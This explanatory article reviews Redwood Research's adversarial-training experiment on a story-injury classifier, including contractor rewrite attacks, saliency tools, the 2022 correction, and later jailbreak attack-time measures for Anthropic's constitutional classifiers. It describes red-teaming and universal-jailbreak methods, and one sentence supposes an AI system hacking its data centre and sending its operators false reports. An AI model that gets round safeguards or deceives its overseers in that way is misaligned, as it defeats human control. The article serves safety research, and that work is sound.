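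The misses are also hard to interpret. They included only four different snippets, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. In that snippet, a character thinks that they won't die forgotten, then sighs, "Not like Alex." The first three classifiers missed it and +tool-assisted caught it. But +tool-assisted missed a different snippet, in which someone tells a man called Logan that he didn't look so good last time. Logan might have been hurt, or only drunk. When classifiers are this reliable, the number of misses depends partly on what labellers count as injurious.

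Ziegler and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the classifiers at looser thresholds, up to 0.1. This is better evidence that training on the rewrites changed little, because every classifier misses more injuries at looser thresholds and a difference would be easier to see. The filter made injuries about 800 times rarer than in the generator's raw output, but the baseline classifier achieved that with its original training data and a strict threshold.

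### Whether a doubling is enough

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in May 2022 that attack time was the result that mattered and that a doubling was small. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. Several doublings might add up to real safety, but Habryka suspected that the first was much the easiest to achieve. Eleven more doublings would raise the attack time from 26 minutes to about 890 hours.

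Ziegler agreed that there was a long way to go, but thought the final classifier was robust by the standards of machine learning, where almost every model is trivial to break. A team member later reported breaking a sentiment classifier from Meta's Dynabench project by hand in about ten minutes, but needing the tools to break Redwood's. Some of that robustness did not come from adversarial training, since contractors without the tools needed 20 minutes per adversarial example even against the baseline classifier.

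Ziegler also blamed the experiment's small scale. About 4,900 rewrites are few for a model with 304 million parameters, and larger models learn more from each example. Larger models also cost more to build, so a developer could spend more on adversarial training without adding much to the total cost.

### The correction of September 2022

In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A month later, writing as dmz, Ziegler said the team had fallen well short of its aim of a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. Redwood added a note to the May post saying it had been too positive.

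The correction included Nate Thomas's exploding-eyes example, which closely resembles the exploding-heart example in the paper's appendix. Both begin with a couple talking about a garden and end with a man dying instantly amid military jargon. They are probably variants of one discovery, so they show that the classifier can miss a plainly stated death, but not how many different ways it can be made to do so.

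Ziegler also reported, from a quick follow-up analysis, that the classifier rated more than 99% of the validation-set rewrites safe at a cut-off of 0.5, which corresponds to an even chance of injury. People had labelled most of them injurious. Yet the paper reports very few misses on the same kind of data at the strict threshold of 0.0018. The two results are compatible if most of these rewrites score between 0.0018 and 0.5. The classifier would then have learned to score them slightly higher, which was enough for the strict threshold to reject them. Training may not explain all of that increase, since contractors collecting these rewrites only had to get the score below 0.05.

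### Why the classifier stayed fragile

Ziegler suggested several reasons for the failure and called them informed speculation. Nobody ran the experiments that would distinguish between them, but other results are relevant to each one.

Ziegler thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The 99% figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it comes from rewrites the classifier had not trained on. It shows that the classifier generalised poorly, but not whether it had learned the training examples. When the team repeated the adversarial examples three to five times more in training, the effect was close to zero.

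Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, tested the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, a much larger model, and described the result in the comments on the correction. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it reliably found the injury when Pope's instructions made it go through the text step by step. Pope had to adjust the wording of those instructions because a more common version often produced confused reasoning.

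Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, since the example came from an attack on Redwood's classifier. He thought it mattered more how easily someone with the tools could find a failure in the new model. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned in steps, and agreed that attacking the reasoning version would be interesting. The tools would need changes, because a model that writes out its reasoning has no single score to compute a saliency map from. Thomas was right that one borrowed example cannot measure robustness, but Pope's trial suggests that size alone would not have fixed this failure.

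Later evidence supports this conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

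Another of Ziegler's explanations was that the contractors' instructions had rewarded borderline examples. The labels support this, since labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples but only 0.39% of ordinary snippets. One of the questions dmz listed for future work was whether training on severe examples would have removed the worst failures.

The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites. Ziegler proposed collecting them in many small rounds and retraining after each, so that old tactics would quickly stop working. This is plausible given how often contractors reused their tactics, but the project did not compare frequent and infrequent updates.

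More frequent updates might also have addressed perhaps the most troubling possibility, that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of an attack instead of injury. In the training set, 79% of rewrites had positive labels (probably including those marked "Unsure"), compared with about 10% of the original story snippets, so the classifier could improve its predictions simply by rejecting text full of odd substitutions. Unaided attacks also took longer, so the gain was not confined to text edited with the menu, but the classifier had trained on handwritten attacks as well. One useful test would be to edit harmless stories with the tool and count how many the classifier wrongly rejects. The paper gives false positive rates only for ordinary snippets.

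Finally, Ziegler blamed the task. A classifier could miss an injury simply because it had not understood the story. But the disasters that worry alignment researchers, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and feeding its operators false reports, require skill, and a system could avoid them by not attempting them. Ziegler suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself, so that a model too weak to describe an injury would almost never fail. In the August interview, Ziegler had also wanted to define failure narrowly for testing and more broadly for training, to leave a margin of safety.

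This fits the misses in the random test, which were all hints that required some inference. It fits the exploding eyes example less well, because that sentence states outright that the man died, and the classifier reliably caught such plain statements in ordinary stories.

Ziegler denied that the project had demonstrated a negative result, since the team might have made so many mistakes in its execution. The project was evidence that a team making many mistakes on a hard task should not expect robustness, but it provided little evidence about easier tasks and better execution. By the same reasoning, it gave little support to Ziegler's continued view that adversarial training was among the most promising approaches to high-stakes alignment.

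### Later judgments

A reader asked why Redwood was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simple tasks where a program could check for failures. An adviser on that later work wrote that Redwood gave it up after several months of slower progress than the team wanted.

The adviser was answering critics who considered the original failure predictable, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make models robust to adversarial examples. The adviser argued that any ambitious project that fails can look doomed in hindsight, and that Redwood's mistake was in the execution, because it should have discovered much sooner that its methods were not working. The critics accepted that the problem was worth choosing but still thought that more reading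 beforehand would have helped.

Habryka, reviewing the correction later, called the project reasonable and praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results. Redwood's own view of the project became harsher. In January 2026, talking with Greenblatt on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris said that it had gone "surprisingly badly". Shlegeris wished that Redwood had started with a one-month project, on the assumption that its first paper would be poor. By this account, Redwood overstated its results because it felt pressure to look strong while competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff.

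Shlegeris also regretted that the work had so little influence. Anthropic later built constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its chatbots for dangerous information about weapons. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, one of the researchers on that work, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it had not had much influence. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thought that Anthropic had made good progress without elaborate tools, and that employees' time had limited its work more than contractors' speed. He added that developers now rely much more on language models to generate attacks.

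One reader of the correction asked whether Redwood would repeat the experiment with newer, larger models. Nobody answered, and no such repeat seems to have appeared.

### Attack time as a measure

Ziegler and colleagues proposed attack time as a measure of reliability because very low failure rates are hard to estimate directly. Others have since measured safeguards in a similar way. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break the other. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

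Anthropic uses both hours and success rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimated that outside attackers spent 4,720 hours on the original classifiers, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The interval is wide because the researchers had to infer working time from usage logs and a survey.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that kind of system with a newer one that judges each answer together with the question. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half as many per query. Four of the weaknesses in the older system worked on every target question, and attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. The newer system had one such weakness, which took 100 hours to find.

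Like Redwood's test on ordinary stories, these comparisons rest on too few failures. If the two systems were equally weak and each query were an independent attempt, the newer one would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack. Redwood's attack times are based on about 1,300 successful rewrites across the four classifiers, so their intervals are narrow. But Redwood's contractors only had to get one sentence past a classifier whose score they could see, so the minutes they took cannot be compared directly with the hours taken in the later tests.

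Attack times also depend heavily on the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested another system for which nobody in their paid programme found a jailbreak that worked in full on all the target questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.
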